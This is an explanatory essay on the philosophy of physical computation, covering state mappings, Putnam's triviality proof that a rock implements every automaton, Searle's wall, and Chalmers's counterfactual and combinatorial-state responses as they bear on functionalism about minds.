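# What a computation means: how far a physical process or a pattern of symbols determines what it represents

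## What does it mean to read a physical process as a computation?

A computation, in the mathematical sense, is a procedure that turns strings of symbols into other strings by fixed rules. Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and other logicians worked out the theory of such procedures in the 1930s. Their theory concerns abstract objects, not physical systems. Yet people say that a laptop runs a program, and many cognitive scientists say that a brain does something similar. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out "implementation", and they disagree about what it requires.

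Most people would say that a smartphone and a human brain compute, and that a rock and a bucket of water do not. Kersten (2026), reviewing Anderson and Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, remarks that this distinction is harder to justify than one might expect. Computers can model rocks and buckets too, so whether a computer can model something does not separate the two groups. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes, a program that predicts how a planetary system moves gives no reason to think that the planets compute.

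### From voltages to symbols, and from symbols to things

Suppose four wires on a chip are at 3.1, 0.2, 2.9 and 3.3 volts, and an engineer counts anything below 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything above 2 volts as a 1. She then reads the wires as the marks 1011. Her rule is a state mapping, which assigns physical states of a system to the formal states of a program or machine. It ignores nearly everything about the wires, including their temperature and the difference between 2.9 and 3.3 volts.

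The marks do not yet stand for anything. If the four places are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, as in ordinary binary notation, 1011 is 8 + 2 + 1, or 11. Programmers who need negative numbers usually use two's complement, in which the leftmost of the four places is worth −8, so the same marks are −8 + 2 + 1, or −5. Someone who reads the marks from right to left in ordinary notation gets 1101, which is 13. Such choices are routine in computing. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering cites the different formats for signed numbers and the different orders in which machines store bytes. A meaning assignment is a rule that fixes what the formal states stand for, and a reading is a state mapping together with a meaning assignment.

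The meanings we assign usually go beyond numbers. The 11 may be a price in pounds, the −5 an overdraft or a penalty in a game, and the 13 somebody's age. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan separates mathematical content, such as the number eleven, from cognitive content, such as the position of a hand that someone is about to move. Content here means whatever a state or symbol represents, and Egan calls the physical state or structure that carries it the vehicle.

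Both steps leave room for choice. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, points out that the same physical states can be grouped in different ways, and the same groups can be interpreted in different ways, so the same gate can count as an AND gate or an OR gate. The boundary between the steps is slightly blurry. If an engineer called the low voltages 1 and the high ones 0, the four wires would carry 0100, or 4. That swap can count as part of either step, since "0" and "1" are only names for two groups of voltages. But only the state mapping determines which voltages are grouped together.

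Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, uses an adding machine to explain why a second step is needed. Addition relates numbers, and numbers are not states of any machine. The machine has button presses and displays, and its mechanism leads from the presses to the displays. It adds because there is an interpretation under which the display always stands for the sum of the numbers that the presses stand for. Cummins pictures this as London's Tower Bridge, with the physical process along the lower span, the arithmetic along the upper one, and the interpretation as the towers that join them.

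Suppose a circuit turns 1011 into 1100. If the digits are read as unsigned binary, it has gone from 11 to 12, and if they are read as two's complement, from −5 to −4. If the circuit treats its other four-bit inputs the same way, it adds one on both readings, except where the count wraps around (from 15 to 0 in unsigned binary, and from 7 to −8 in two's complement). But if the digits are read from right to left as unsigned binary, the same step goes from 13 to 3, which is not adding one. The circuit's behavior therefore counts against some interpretations but still leaves more than one possible.

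The shopkeeper, the customers and the manufacturer settle which of the remaining interpretations applies to a shop's till by treating its display as pounds and pence. Content of this sort is derived, because it depends on a user or viewer. A customer's belief that she owes eleven pounds, however, seems to be about money whether or not anybody interprets her. Content that does not depend on a user or viewer is the system's own. Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, similarly contrasts mental representations, which seem to have their content independently of an observer, with computing artefacts, which have theirs through a user or a context.

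Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, hold that ascribing content to something is a useful device for predicting what it will do. Others think content is a real property of some states but disagree about what produces it.

Cummins imagines that someone has crossed the wires of the adding machine's display. The figure "5" still means five to the people looking at it, although it might function as seven in the machine's workings. A mark's conventional meaning can therefore fail to match its role inside the device.

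### Automata and traces

The simplest abstract machines in the theory of computation are finite-state automata. Each has a finite list of states and rules for moving from one state to the next, with or without inputs. Here is one with two states, A and B, that takes in one binary digit at a time.

| State now | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | B |
| B | B | A |

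A 0 leaves the machine in its current state, and a 1 switches it to the other. If it starts in A and reads 1011 from left to right, its states are A, B, B, A, B. This sequence is called a trace. It lists the states the machine passes through on one run but leaves out the transitions it would have made on other runs.

A trace contains less information than the machine's table. The run on 1011 never uses the entry for state A and input 0, so an otherwise identical machine that moved from A to B on a 0 would leave the same trace on this input.

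The table also doesn't determine what A and B represent. The machine may be checking whether the number of 1s so far is even (A) or odd (B). It may equally be a lamp's push-button, where A means off, B means on, and each 1 is a press. A textbook that named the states "even" and "odd" would implicitly assign them a meaning.

### The simple mapping account

When does a lump of matter implement a table like this one? The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an early and influential answer in papers of 1960 and 1967, and Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the simple mapping account. It needs only a state mapping. In the version that Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, sets out, a physical system P implements a formal machine M just in case some rule f does two jobs:

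1. f groups the microphysical states of P into types and assigns each type to a state of M.
2. Whenever P is in a state that f assigns to m₁, and M has a transition from m₁ to m₂, P goes into a state that f assigns to m₂.

Physical states have to be grouped because physics ordinarily describes a system as having a continuum of states, while a formal machine has at most as many states as there are whole numbers. Each group corresponds to one formal state, as with the engineer's voltage bands. Once the bands are fixed, we can test whether the circuit implements the machine by checking that the wires' voltage bands match the table at every step.

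The condition is easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, then T+2, then T+3. An automaton even simpler than the one above has no inputs and alternates between 0 and 1. If we assign T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, so on the simple mapping account it has implemented the automaton. The account requires a match only with the transitions that took place, regardless of what the rock would have done on a cloudy day.

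This account has attractions, even though it counts a warm rock as computing. It matches what computer scientists do. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, observes that they describe ticket dispensers and traffic-light controllers as finite-state machines whenever the description is useful, without asking what the designers intended or how the parts inside act on one another. He compares this to writing down a differential equation for a physical system. The account also adds no substantial assumptions to the mathematical theory of computation. And it explains why one program can run on machines built from quite different materials, since it requires only a pattern of transitions.

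Schweizer also gives an example meant to show that the definition should require nothing stronger. He works out by hand the steps of a small Turing machine, an automaton that can read and write on a tape, and then types the successive configurations into a document. No line on the page causes the next, but he still counts the typed sequence as a physical run of the machine because each step is the one the rules prescribe. Someone who wants causes in the definition can reply that Schweizer did the computing and the page is only a record of it. The example will probably not persuade anyone who already held that view, but it does show how much depends on whether a correct record of the steps is enough.

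Philosophers had their own reasons for liking the account. Curtis-Trudel mentions that it rests on structure-preserving maps, which mathematicians already understand well, and that it covers a wide range of machine models. It also defines computation without appealing to meaning. This helps anyone who hopes to explain thought by computation, because the explanation would be circular if the definition of computation already relied on thoughts and their meanings.

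Many philosophers have since decided that the account is too permissive. Putnam himself came to argue that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reports and disputes this claim.

### What hangs on it for minds

The dispute grew beyond rocks and ticket dispensers because of functionalism, the view that mental states are fixed by the roles they play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives an avowedly simplistic example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the wish to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity may play this role. On this view, a creature made of other materials would also be in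 pain if something in it played the same role.

Putnam's early version described the roles with a machine table. Each line has the form "in state S, on input I, go into state S′ and produce output O", and the mental states are the states the table lists. He preferred tables that give probabilities for the next state, but the idea is the same. Williams stresses that a functionalist can hold that roles fix mental states without holding that the roles are computational. Many functionalists hold both, and Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, defends the strong thesis that the right kind of computational structure suffices for having a mind.

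Suppose that the computation a system runs depends on who is interpreting it. Anna finds a state mapping under which a server runs the program for pain, and Ben finds one under which it runs a spreadsheet. If a system's computation determines whether it has a mind, then the interpreter determines whether it has a mind. Whether the server is in pain would then depend on whether we use Anna's mapping or Ben's, which is very hard to accept.

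One can object that many respectable facts depend on how we look at things. Curtis-Trudel borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which a person holding a pile of playing cards cannot say what number it is until he knows whether to count cards or packs. The pile is fifty-two cards or one pack, but counting is still meaningful because the question "how many cards?" has a definite answer. Curtis-Trudel argues that computational descriptions are similarly definite once the context settles how to regard the system. This is a good defence of computer science, but it does less for functionalism about pain, because a person in agony is still in agony when we change how we describe her.

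The argument has two premises, and philosophers have attacked both. Chalmers rejects the idea that an interpreter fixes computation, and looks for conditions strict enough to make implementation an objective matter. Schweizer accepts that computational descriptions are human conventions, and concludes that the kind of computational theory of mind this undermines was never worth holding. The essay on Reducing Suffering goes further and accepts something close to the conclusion, arguing that consciousness and emotions are themselves things that people attribute to physical systems.

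Two questions are easily confused here. The question of implementation is which computation a device runs, that is, whether its wires and circuits follow one table or another. The question of interpretation is what the symbols are about, such as whether 1011 means eleven pounds, five below zero or nothing at all. Williams argues that much of the literature has confused the two by raising a problem about implementation and then offering a theory of interpretation to solve it. She treats whether a device is adding or multiplying as a question of interpretation, which seems right, because calling a process "adding" already brings in numbers.

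Defenders of the semantic account of computation deny that what a system computes is independent of what its states represent. They hold, in Jerry Fodor's slogan, that there is "no computation without representation", and Shagrir argues that what a system's states represent in the world helps to determine which mathematical function it computes. Even if he is right, someone can know one without knowing the other. A technician could know a till's full transition table without knowing whether it counts pounds or yen, and customers read prices off its display without knowing its program.

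## Can any object be read as running any program?

Putnam presented his claim about open systems as a theorem, with a proof in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock, a wall or a person. Philosophers call such reasoning a triviality argument because it concludes that, on a given account of implementation, nearly every system implements nearly every computation. If a rock implements every automaton, and implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, then the rock has a mind. As Chalmers describes the choice, we must either accept an extreme panpsychism, on which even rocks have minds, or reject, as Putnam did, the view that the right computation is enough for a mind.

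### Putnam's proof

Putnam's proof concerns automata without inputs or outputs. Each state of such an automaton has exactly one successor, so the starting state determines the whole run. His example alternates between two states, A and B, and he sets out to show that any open system, such as a rock, implements it between 12:00 and 12:07.

Putnam starts with his Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. According to this principle, an ordinary open system, such as a rock, is never in the same maximal state at two different times, because electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from some natural clock is always reaching it. A system's maximal state is its physical condition in complete detail. Chalmers suspects that there are exceptions, since signals from several sources might cancel out. He accepts the principle anyway, because a proof that covered only non-repeating systems would still be a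 strong result.

The construction then takes four steps:

1. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals, the first starting at 12:00 and the last at 12:06.
2. For each interval, collect all the maximal states that the rock passes through during it. Call the collections s₁ to s₇.
3. Define the physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and the physical state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
4. Adopt the state mapping that assigns a to A and b to B.

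The rock is in state a during the first minute, in state b during the second, and so on, so under this mapping it runs through ABABABA, as the automaton's rules require. The noncyclical principle keeps the seven collections from overlapping. If the rock's condition at 12:00:30 came back at 12:01:30, it would belong to both s₁ and s₂ and would have to count as both A and B.

The same method works for machines that do more than alternate between two states. If a machine cycles through four states, A, B, C and D, its run over seven steps is ABCDABC, so we assign s₁ and s₅ to A, s₂ and s₆ to B, s₃ and s₇ to C, and s₄ to D. For a longer run, we use more intervals.

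Some critics object that Putnam's physical states change with time, as if a meant "whatever the rock is doing in the odd minutes". Chalmers calls this a misreading. The clock times are used only to pick out the collections, and after that s₁ is a fixed set of physical conditions that the rock could in principle be in at midnight. Other critics are more troubled that a and b are arbitrary collections of unrelated conditions. Chalmers doesn't pursue this objection because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it, although one might hope to draw the line by the length of the mapping rule.

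### The pail and the wall

A similar argument predates Putnam's. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, mentions an example from the 1970s that philosophers attribute to Ian Hinckfuss. Hinckfuss pointed out that a bucket of water standing in the sun has the functional organization of a human being if we group the water's states suitably.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle asserts that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would run any program, including any program that the brain runs.

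These arguments differ in how much they claim and how well they are supported. Hinckfuss's pail is a single object with a single, very complicated organization, and the example relies mainly on our sense that a great deal goes on in a bucket of water. Searle generalizes to every program, but only for objects that are complex enough, and he offers no proof. Shagrir finds Searle's wording loose in other ways too. For example, Searle's statement that every object is a digital computer under some description could mean that every object can simulate every algorithm, or only that every object carries out at least one. Putnam's theorem has a proof and covers any ordinary open system, however simple, but it applies only to automata without inputs.

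Putnam's proof shows at most that Searle's wall matches one session of the word processor WordStar, although people often treat it as the missing support for Searle's claim that the wall runs the program. The University of Pittsburgh's *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?* (2009) reports that the philosopher Mark Sprevak began a talk with the wall, in which so many atoms interact that some pattern among them quite likely matches the activity of a computer running a word processor. The report then credits Putnam with proving this by labelling successive states. But a word processor responds to keystrokes, and Putnam acknowledged that his proof does not carry over directly to machines with inputs.

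In 1996, Jack Copeland gave a proof closer to Searle's claim. As Shagrir summarizes it, Copeland starts from a specification of a machine and its algorithm, and shows that we can always label the parts of an object so that the specification is true of it, provided that the object has enough distinguishable parts and the labels can move between them. Suppose the program requires a certain memory register to hold 0 and then 1. We let one patch of plaster stand for the register holding 0 at the first step and a different patch stand for it holding 1 at the next, so the plaster itself need not change. Copeland took this result as a reason to criticize the notion of implementation behind it. His proof uses the inner parts of the object, whereas Putnam's treats each total state of the rock as a single unit.

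### Matching a run without matching the machine

Even if we accept Putnam's mapping, it matches the rock only with the sequence ABABABA, which is a trace. The two-state machine tabulated earlier leaves the same trace if it starts in A and reads six 1s. So does a five-state machine that alternates between A and B but also has rules for C, D and E, which never apply if it starts in A. The rock's states over the seven minutes therefore don't determine which of these machines it implements. Chalmers, who credits the observation to Joseph O'Rourke, says that going through the sequence is necessary but not sufficient for implementing Putnam's automaton.

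Chalmers makes two objections, both based on his reading of a rule such as "A goes to B". He takes it to mean that if the system were in state a, it would go into state b, however it had come to be in a. It isn't enough that b followed a on the occasions when a occurred.

His reliability objection concerns the transitions that took place. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have been slightly cooler, and its detailed condition would very probably have belonged to none of the seven collections, so it would have been in neither a nor b. Putnam's mapping fits only the surroundings as they actually were. Putnam relied on the rock's openness to outside influences to establish that it is never in the same condition twice, but that openness also makes its transitions unreliable.

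Putnam did try to show that being in state a causes the rock to go into state b. He imagines a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in state a at a certain moment and knows the boundary conditions, meaning the influences reaching the rock from outside, both then and later. Using the laws of nature and the continuity of physical fields, this being can work out the rock's exact condition and everything it will do until 12:07. Chalmers replies that the being should not be given the later boundary conditions, because a cause in one minute should settle what happens in the next without our also having to specify what the surroundings will do then.

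The counterfactual objection concerns the transitions that did not take place. For the five-state machine, Putnam's construction assigns no physical state to C, D or E, because the machine never entered those states during the run. We could assign them some conditions that the rock was never in, but we would have no reason to expect those conditions to follow one another in the right order. The rock never broke the rule for C during the seven minutes, but only because the rule never applied, so this doesn't show that the rock would have followed it.

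Chalmers therefore strengthens the definition. The mapping must cover every state of the automaton, and for every transition in the automaton's table, the physical state matched to the first state must cause the system to enter the one matched to the next. This must hold even for transitions that did not occur, a requirement called the counterfactual condition. Chalmers thinks this condition also answers Searle's wall example. Even if the wall's molecules happen to correspond to WordStar for a while, they almost certainly lack the causal organization needed to have continued correctly from the program's other states.

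Putnam anticipated the objection that the rock must also satisfy a counterfactual, namely that it would not have gone into state b if it had not been in state a. He answered that such claims depend on how similar other possible situations are to the actual one, and that this similarity is even vaguer than the notion we are trying to explain. Chalmers can avoid this reply because he requires only that the system go into b in all, or perhaps most, of the situations in which it is in a, regardless of which situation is most similar to ours. He draws a comparison with the law of gravity, which would not be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual surroundings.

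A supporter of the simple mapping account can refuse to add the counterfactual condition, as Schweizer in effect did when he counted a typed list of configurations as a run of a Turing machine. But Chalmers seems right that a rock matching one path through an automaton's table implements only that path, because the whole table defines the automaton.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that a physical system needs only two additional parts, a clock and a dial, to meet both objections. A clock is any subsystem that reliably goes through a sequence of different states, whatever happens around it. A dial is any subsystem that has as many states as we need and stays in whichever one somebody puts it in. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems probably contain both. Radioactive decay might provide the clock, and a mark on a rock's surface could serve as a dial.

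David Chalmers claims that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. To prove it, he labels the states of the system [i, j], where i is the state of the clock and j is the setting of the dial. A system that starts in [1, 1] goes reliably to [2, 1], then to [3, 1], and so on, because the clock advances while the dial does not move.

Suppose the five-state machine has the rules A to B, B to A, C to D, D to E, and E to A. If the dial is actually at 1, we assign [1, 1] to A, [2, 1] to B, [3, 1] to A, and so on down the column. This covers the actual run but leaves out C, D and E. So we assign [1, 2] to one of the missing states, C, and follow the machine's rules down a new column.

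| Clock state | Dial at 1 (the actual run) | Dial at 2 (never used) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | E |
| 4 | B | A |
| 5 | A | B |
| 6 | B | A |

If any state were still missing, we would start another column with the dial at 3. The automaton has finitely many states, so we eventually cover them all. We then map each formal state to all the labels under which it appears, so E is [3, 2], and A is [1, 1], [3, 1], [5, 1], [4, 2] or [6, 2].

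This mapping satisfies the stronger definition. A passing cloud doesn't affect it, because the clock runs the same way in any weather. The rules for C, D and E now match transitions the system would make. If it had been in [1, 2], for example, it would have gone to [2, 2], as the rule from C to D requires. The last clock state in the table still has no successor. Chalmers fixes this by supposing a clock that never runs out of new states, and he thinks many continuous systems probably contain one.

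So a slightly weaker form of Putnam's theorem holds even under a definition designed to block it. The clock supplies only a reliable succession of different states, and whoever fills in the table has to work out the automaton's run first. John Norton, who wrote the Pittsburgh report, similarly guessed that the map from the rock to the computation would need to be as richly structured as a computer.

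Chalmers concludes that the problem lies with the automata. In a machine without inputs, each state has only one successor, and there are finitely many states, so every run eventually returns to a state it has already visited and then repeats forever. The five-state machine goes from C through D and E into the loop between A and B. Other machines of this kind may have longer lead-ins, longer loops or several separate paths, but their paths never branch. A clock and a dial can reproduce such a pattern because it has so little structure.

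Chalmers argues that an automaton without inputs is not enough to describe a mind, because people would have thought and acted differently if the world around them had gone differently. A wind-up toy might go through the same sequence of states as a person without thinking at all, and he says the same of a videotape of his own life. He applies the argument even to somebody who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed, who seems to have a mind but no working inputs or outputs. That person's brain would still respond in the right way if something stimulated the visual cortex, so he says we should count inputs from there and not from the eye. He then proposes automata with inputs and separate parts, which are much harder for a physical system to implement.

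This seems a fair answer. Putnam's machine tables of the 1960s had inputs and outputs, so a theorem about machines without inputs doesn't apply to that version of functionalism. Putnam therefore also argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that input-output behavior, because we can map its inner states to the automaton's states however we like. If so, functionalism reduces to behaviorism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways.

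### Accepting the result

Most defenders of a computational theory of mind have responded, as Chalmers did, by setting stricter conditions for implementing a program. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, keeps the simple mapping account. He accepts that a bucket of water implements whatever program the brain implements, but denies that this harms a sensible computational theory of mind.

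He starts by writing out the triviality argument in full. To have a definite example, he supposes that scientists discover that the brain runs a language of thought, a system of sentence-like inner symbols of the kind that Fodor proposed. The premises are then as follows:

1. This bucket of water does not have a mind.
2. Implementing the right formal architecture is fundamental to the brain's being a cognitive system.
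3. The right architecture is the language of thought.
4. There is a mapping between the bucket and the language of thought, so the bucket implements it.
5. Anything that implements the right architecture has a mind.

These premises imply that the bucket has a mind, which contradicts the opening premise. Other defenders of computation deny that the bucket implements the architecture. Schweizer instead rejects the computational sufficiency thesis, which holds that implementing the architecture is enough for a mind. He calls the general form of the triviality argument invalid, which is true if the argument omits that thesis. With all five premises included, the argument is valid, and Schweizer is rejecting one of them.

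Schweizer's reason is that no other science has such a thesis. Geologists have no simple sufficient condition for being a tectonic plate, and biologists have none for being a brain. They apply these categories where they are useful, and they have to decide how to classify some borderline cases. Schweizer thinks the same is true of minds. Living things range from amoebas through insects and birds to apes and humans, and he thinks any point chosen as the start of mentality would be arbitrary. On his view, having a mind is a matter of degree across many capacities, such as learning a language or planning a course of action.

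A computational theory of mind should begin from the capacities it is meant to explain. A bucket of water has none of these capacities, so Schweizer answers "Yes, and so what?" to anyone who points out that it also implements the language of thought.

Schweizer does restrict which mappings scientists should use. He borrows Godfrey-Smith's example of a vending machine whose inputs have to be real coins and whose outputs have to be real cans of cola. Schweizer adds that the formal states in between should correspond to the chain of causes that leads from the coin to the can. A useful mapping of the brain would likewise follow the neural processes that produce speech and action, and predict both what a person says and which brain state comes next. He calls this an explanatory/causal mapping. It also lets him answer Putnam's charge of behaviorism, which depends on our being free to map the inner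 states however we like.

These restrictions look a lot like the conditions that Chalmers and others build into the definition of implementation. Schweizer, though, treats them as part of a particular scientific project, not as a way to separate real implementations from fake ones. He holds that computation rests on an "observer-dependent act of ascription", partly because we have to impose discrete steps on continuous physical processes. A spring-driven clock can serve as a timekeeper, a temperature detector or a doorstop, and none of these descriptions is more basic than the others. But only some computational descriptions let us predict what a system will do, and he regards predictive success as objective.

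In his Pittsburgh talk, Sprevak reviewed seven responses and counted a similar anti-realist position among the two most promising. He paired it with his own suggestion that a computer works on representations that somebody has created. On this view, aliens who took the trouble to find representations in a brick wall could use it as their computer. Curtis-Trudel's appeal to context is also meant to work even if every object implements every computation.

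Schweizer's response is a strong defence of cognitive science. A brain model that predicts speech errors is no less useful to researchers if a bucket of water also satisfies it under some bizarre mapping. Although Schweizer is very permissive about which objects compute, he is quite strict about what a computational explanation must contain. He complains that many supposed examples of computation in the brain name an input and an output but give no steps between them. For example, researchers say that a neural system computes the position of the eyes from their velocity by integration, but they do not say which procedure it follows. On his view, such an account does not yet specify a computation.

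Schweizer's appeal to capacities works less well for a person who is conscious but completely paralysed. Like the bucket, she produces no behavior to explain. Schweizer can point out that her brain resembles the brains of people who do talk and plan. That resemblance gives us a reason to believe she has a mind, but it seems odd to say that her having one depends on what other people's brains can do. Chalmers can answer more easily by appealing to how her own brain would respond.

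Pain is a harder case for Schweizer. We may partly decide whether an amoeba's reactions count as cognition, just as geologists partly decide what counts as a tectonic plate. It seems much less plausible that scientific convenience could help determine whether an animal is in pain. Schweizer describes the mind as an ensemble of capacities, which suits language and planning better than feelings.

The server runs the program for pain under Anna's mapping and a spreadsheet under Ben's. Schweizer can say that neither mapping settles whether the server is in pain, which avoids the absurd conclusion that an interpreter could put it in pain by choosing a mapping. But on his view, even a complete and correct account of the server's program would not settle the question, though computational functionalists had hoped it would.

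## Do the right parts and causes settle which program is running?

A clock cannot implement a machine that responds to its inputs. The two-state machine tabulated earlier keeps its state when it receives a 0 and changes state when it receives a 1. Suppose we match the first tick of a clock to state A. If the machine then receives a 0, the second tick has to match A, and if it receives a 1, the second tick has to match B. But the clock reaches the same second tick in both cases, and a state mapping cannot assign one physical state to both A and B. So the counterfactual condition is harder to meet for an automaton with inputs.

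Counting shows how much this excludes. An automaton with ten states that takes in one binary digit at a time has twenty entries in its table. Each entry can name any of ten next states, so there are 10²⁰ possible tables. If a device has exactly ten physical states and responds reliably to two kinds of input, we can pair its states with the formal ones in 3,628,800 ways, and each pairing makes one table true of the device. The device therefore satisfies fewer than one in 27 trillion of the tables, and all the tables it satisfies describe the same machine with its states renamed.

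The result is different if the device has many more physical states than the automaton has formal ones. We can sort a hundred physical states into ten groups in up to 10¹⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of tables. Most of these sortings will not fit the table we want, but we can no longer rule out a fit by counting alone.

### A device that remembers its inputs

Chalmers describes a device with enough physical states to exploit this gap. It has an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. This could be a strip of paper on which the device makes a separate mark for each input. If the two-state machine starts in A, we can label the records as follows.

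| Record on the strip | Formal state we assign |
| --- | --- |
| blank | A |
| 0 | A |
| 1 | B |
| 00 | A |
| 01 | B |
| 10 | B |
| 11 | A |

If the strip reads 01 and another 1 arrives, it will read 011, which we label A because the machine's table gives A as the next state. Different histories always leave different records, so no record ever needs two labels. A dial, as in the earlier construction, provides more starting points for any formal states that these histories do not reach. The device's inner states now satisfy every counterfactual in the table. If its outputs also depend on its inputs in the right way, the device implements the automaton.

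Chalmers illustrates the result with two machines. The first outputs zero whatever it receives. The second receives a number and exhaustively calculates whether it is prime, but outputs zero at every step and at the end, whatever the answer. Although their outputs are identical, we would expect only the second to test for primes. But once we attach a dial and an input memory to the first machine, it implements the second.

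Suppose the number is 91 and the prime tester tries one divisor at each step, starting with 2. The zero-outputting device records "91", then a blank for each step without new input. We label the record "91 and six blanks" as the state in which the prime tester has found that 7 divides 91. The device did no division, so whoever wrote the labels had to do it.

Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but thinks we must accept it as long as we use simple finite-state automata. It also revives Putnam's charge that functionalism reduces to behaviorism. Two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would implement the same automata if each carried a dial and a video camera that recorded inputs, so functionalism would differ little from behaviorism.

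He adds a second argument that doesn't depend on the camera. By a theorem about finite-state automata, any two that give the same outputs for the same inputs also implement a common, simpler automaton that does the same. If any structure beyond what a system's behavior requires is irrelevant to its mind, then any two systems that behave alike have the same mental properties. A functionalist who wants to avoid this conclusion must say that the extra structure matters, or describe minds with a different kind of automaton.

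In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz argues that a wall could pass the test with inputs as well. He is replying to Copeland, who wanted to exclude labellings drawn up after the event and labellings that get the counterfactuals wrong. Scheutz treats the wall's boundary as its input region and the interior as the region for inner states. The boundary is also an open system, so by Putnam's principle it is never in exactly the same condition twice. Scheutz can therefore assign its successive conditions to the automaton's inputs, much as Putnam assigned the rock's conditions to inner states.

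Whether this is allowed depends on what may count as an input. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, distinguishes two requirements. The weak one is only that some mapping exists from physical inputs to formal ones, and a wall's boundary can meet it. The strong one also specifies the physical type of the inputs and outputs. For example, a word processor must take keystrokes and produce text, which a wall doesn't do.

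The strong requirement disqualifies the wall, but it doesn't help with the prime tester, because the zero-outputting device can have the right inputs and outputs. Sprevak notes that Peter Godfrey-Smith reached a similar result under even weaker conditions. Even if a system has the right inputs and outputs, its inner states can still be grouped artificially. The strong requirement also fits minds less well than it fits word processors, because a functionalist who thinks creatures made of other materials could feel pain can't insist that their inputs be of the same physical type as ours.

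### Giving each part its own job

Chalmers concludes that finite-state automata are the wrong machines for describing a mind because each of their states is a single unit with no inner structure. He replaces them with combinatorial-state automata, in which each state is a list of substates, one for each part of the machine. Rules determine each part's next substate from the present substates of all the parts and any inputs. To implement the machine, a physical system must have a distinct region for each part, and the regions must together make every transition that the rules require.

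A three-digit mechanical counter is an example. Its state is a list of digits, such as [4, 1, 9], which is followed by [4, 2, 0]. The last digit always advances. The middle digit advances only if the last is 9, and the first advances only if both of the others are 9. A finite-state automaton could also describe the counter, but in that description 419 and 420 would be two unrelated states among a thousand. The combinatorial description adds that a particular wheel carries the middle digit. If somebody had turned only that wheel, setting it to 7, the counter would have gone from [4, 7, 9] to [4, 8, 0].

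This leaves us fewer mappings to choose from. Suppose a device has three wheels with ten positions each, giving it a thousand total states. If we ignore the wheels, we can pair these states with those of the counter in 1000! ways, a number with 2,568 digits. If each wheel has to stand for its own digit, we can only choose how to label the ten positions on each wheel. That leaves about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ mappings, a 20-digit number, and a mapping still has to match all thousand transitions.

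The requirements grow quickly with the number of parts. A machine with a thousand parts, each with ten possible substates, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ total states, and each state needs the right successor. The chance that a random transition table would fit a given mapping is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Real transition tables aren't random, so this isn't the probability that a rock has the structure of a brain, but it shows why an arbitrary object is very unlikely to have that structure by accident.

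The new automata also give Chalmers another way to describe the person who is conscious but completely paralysed. He can describe her brain without inputs, because each neuron would still have behaved differently if other neurons had been in different states.

Giving each part a memory of the inputs is not enough to get around the new condition. Suppose every wheel of the counter recorded its own history and the inputs. The middle wheel would still need to advance only when the last wheel was at 9, and the middle wheel's record doesn't include the last wheel's position. If we combined one wheel's record with different records on the others, the labels would give the wrong next state.

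Each part would therefore have to record the states of all the others. Chalmers imagines three parts holding strings a, b and c. After an input I, every part holds the string abcI, so each string at least triples in length. After a hundred steps the strings are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, and the system soon outgrows the known universe. A system with as many parts as a brain would outgrow it in a fraction of a second.

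He admits that such an impossibly large system would still count as an implementation under his definition, and he thinks it shouldn't. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each formal transition, or requiring the recorded states to be causally relevant to what the system does, but he develops neither idea. A counterexample larger than the universe is not much of a problem for someone worried about whether rocks run programs. It is more of a problem for someone who holds that computation suffices for a mind as a matter of logical necessity, because that claim also covers systems too large to exist.

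### Critics of separate parts

The definition also allows a machine to do a great deal in one step, because the next substate of a part may be any function of all the present substates. A combinatorial-state automaton can hold a number in some of its parts and, one step later, show in another part whether the number is prime. A device that implements this automaton does test for primes, but the automaton doesn't describe how. Chalmers points out that in many machines each part depends only on a few neighbours, and that we can then require the physical parts to depend on one another in the same way. This makes the description more informative, but the definition itself doesn't limit how much a single step can compute.

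Chalmers holds that his account is general because we can translate other kinds of machine into combinatorial-state automata and use the translation to say what it takes to implement them. Sprevak objects that the translations preserve what a machine computes but lose part of how it computes it. For example, a Turing machine has a head, which controls the work, and a tape, which holds the data. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, the head has to pass over every square in between. In the translation, the head and tape are just entries in one long list, and any entry may directly affect any other.

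One could add labels to the list marking which entries belong to the head, and rules that make the machine move through the squares in order. Sprevak thinks this amounts to rebuilding the Turing machine inside the new formalism. Different machines would need different and often incompatible additions. His examples from cognitive science include David Marr's model of early vision, which passes signals through nested filters, and MOSAIC, a model of motor control that works continuously and without a common clock.

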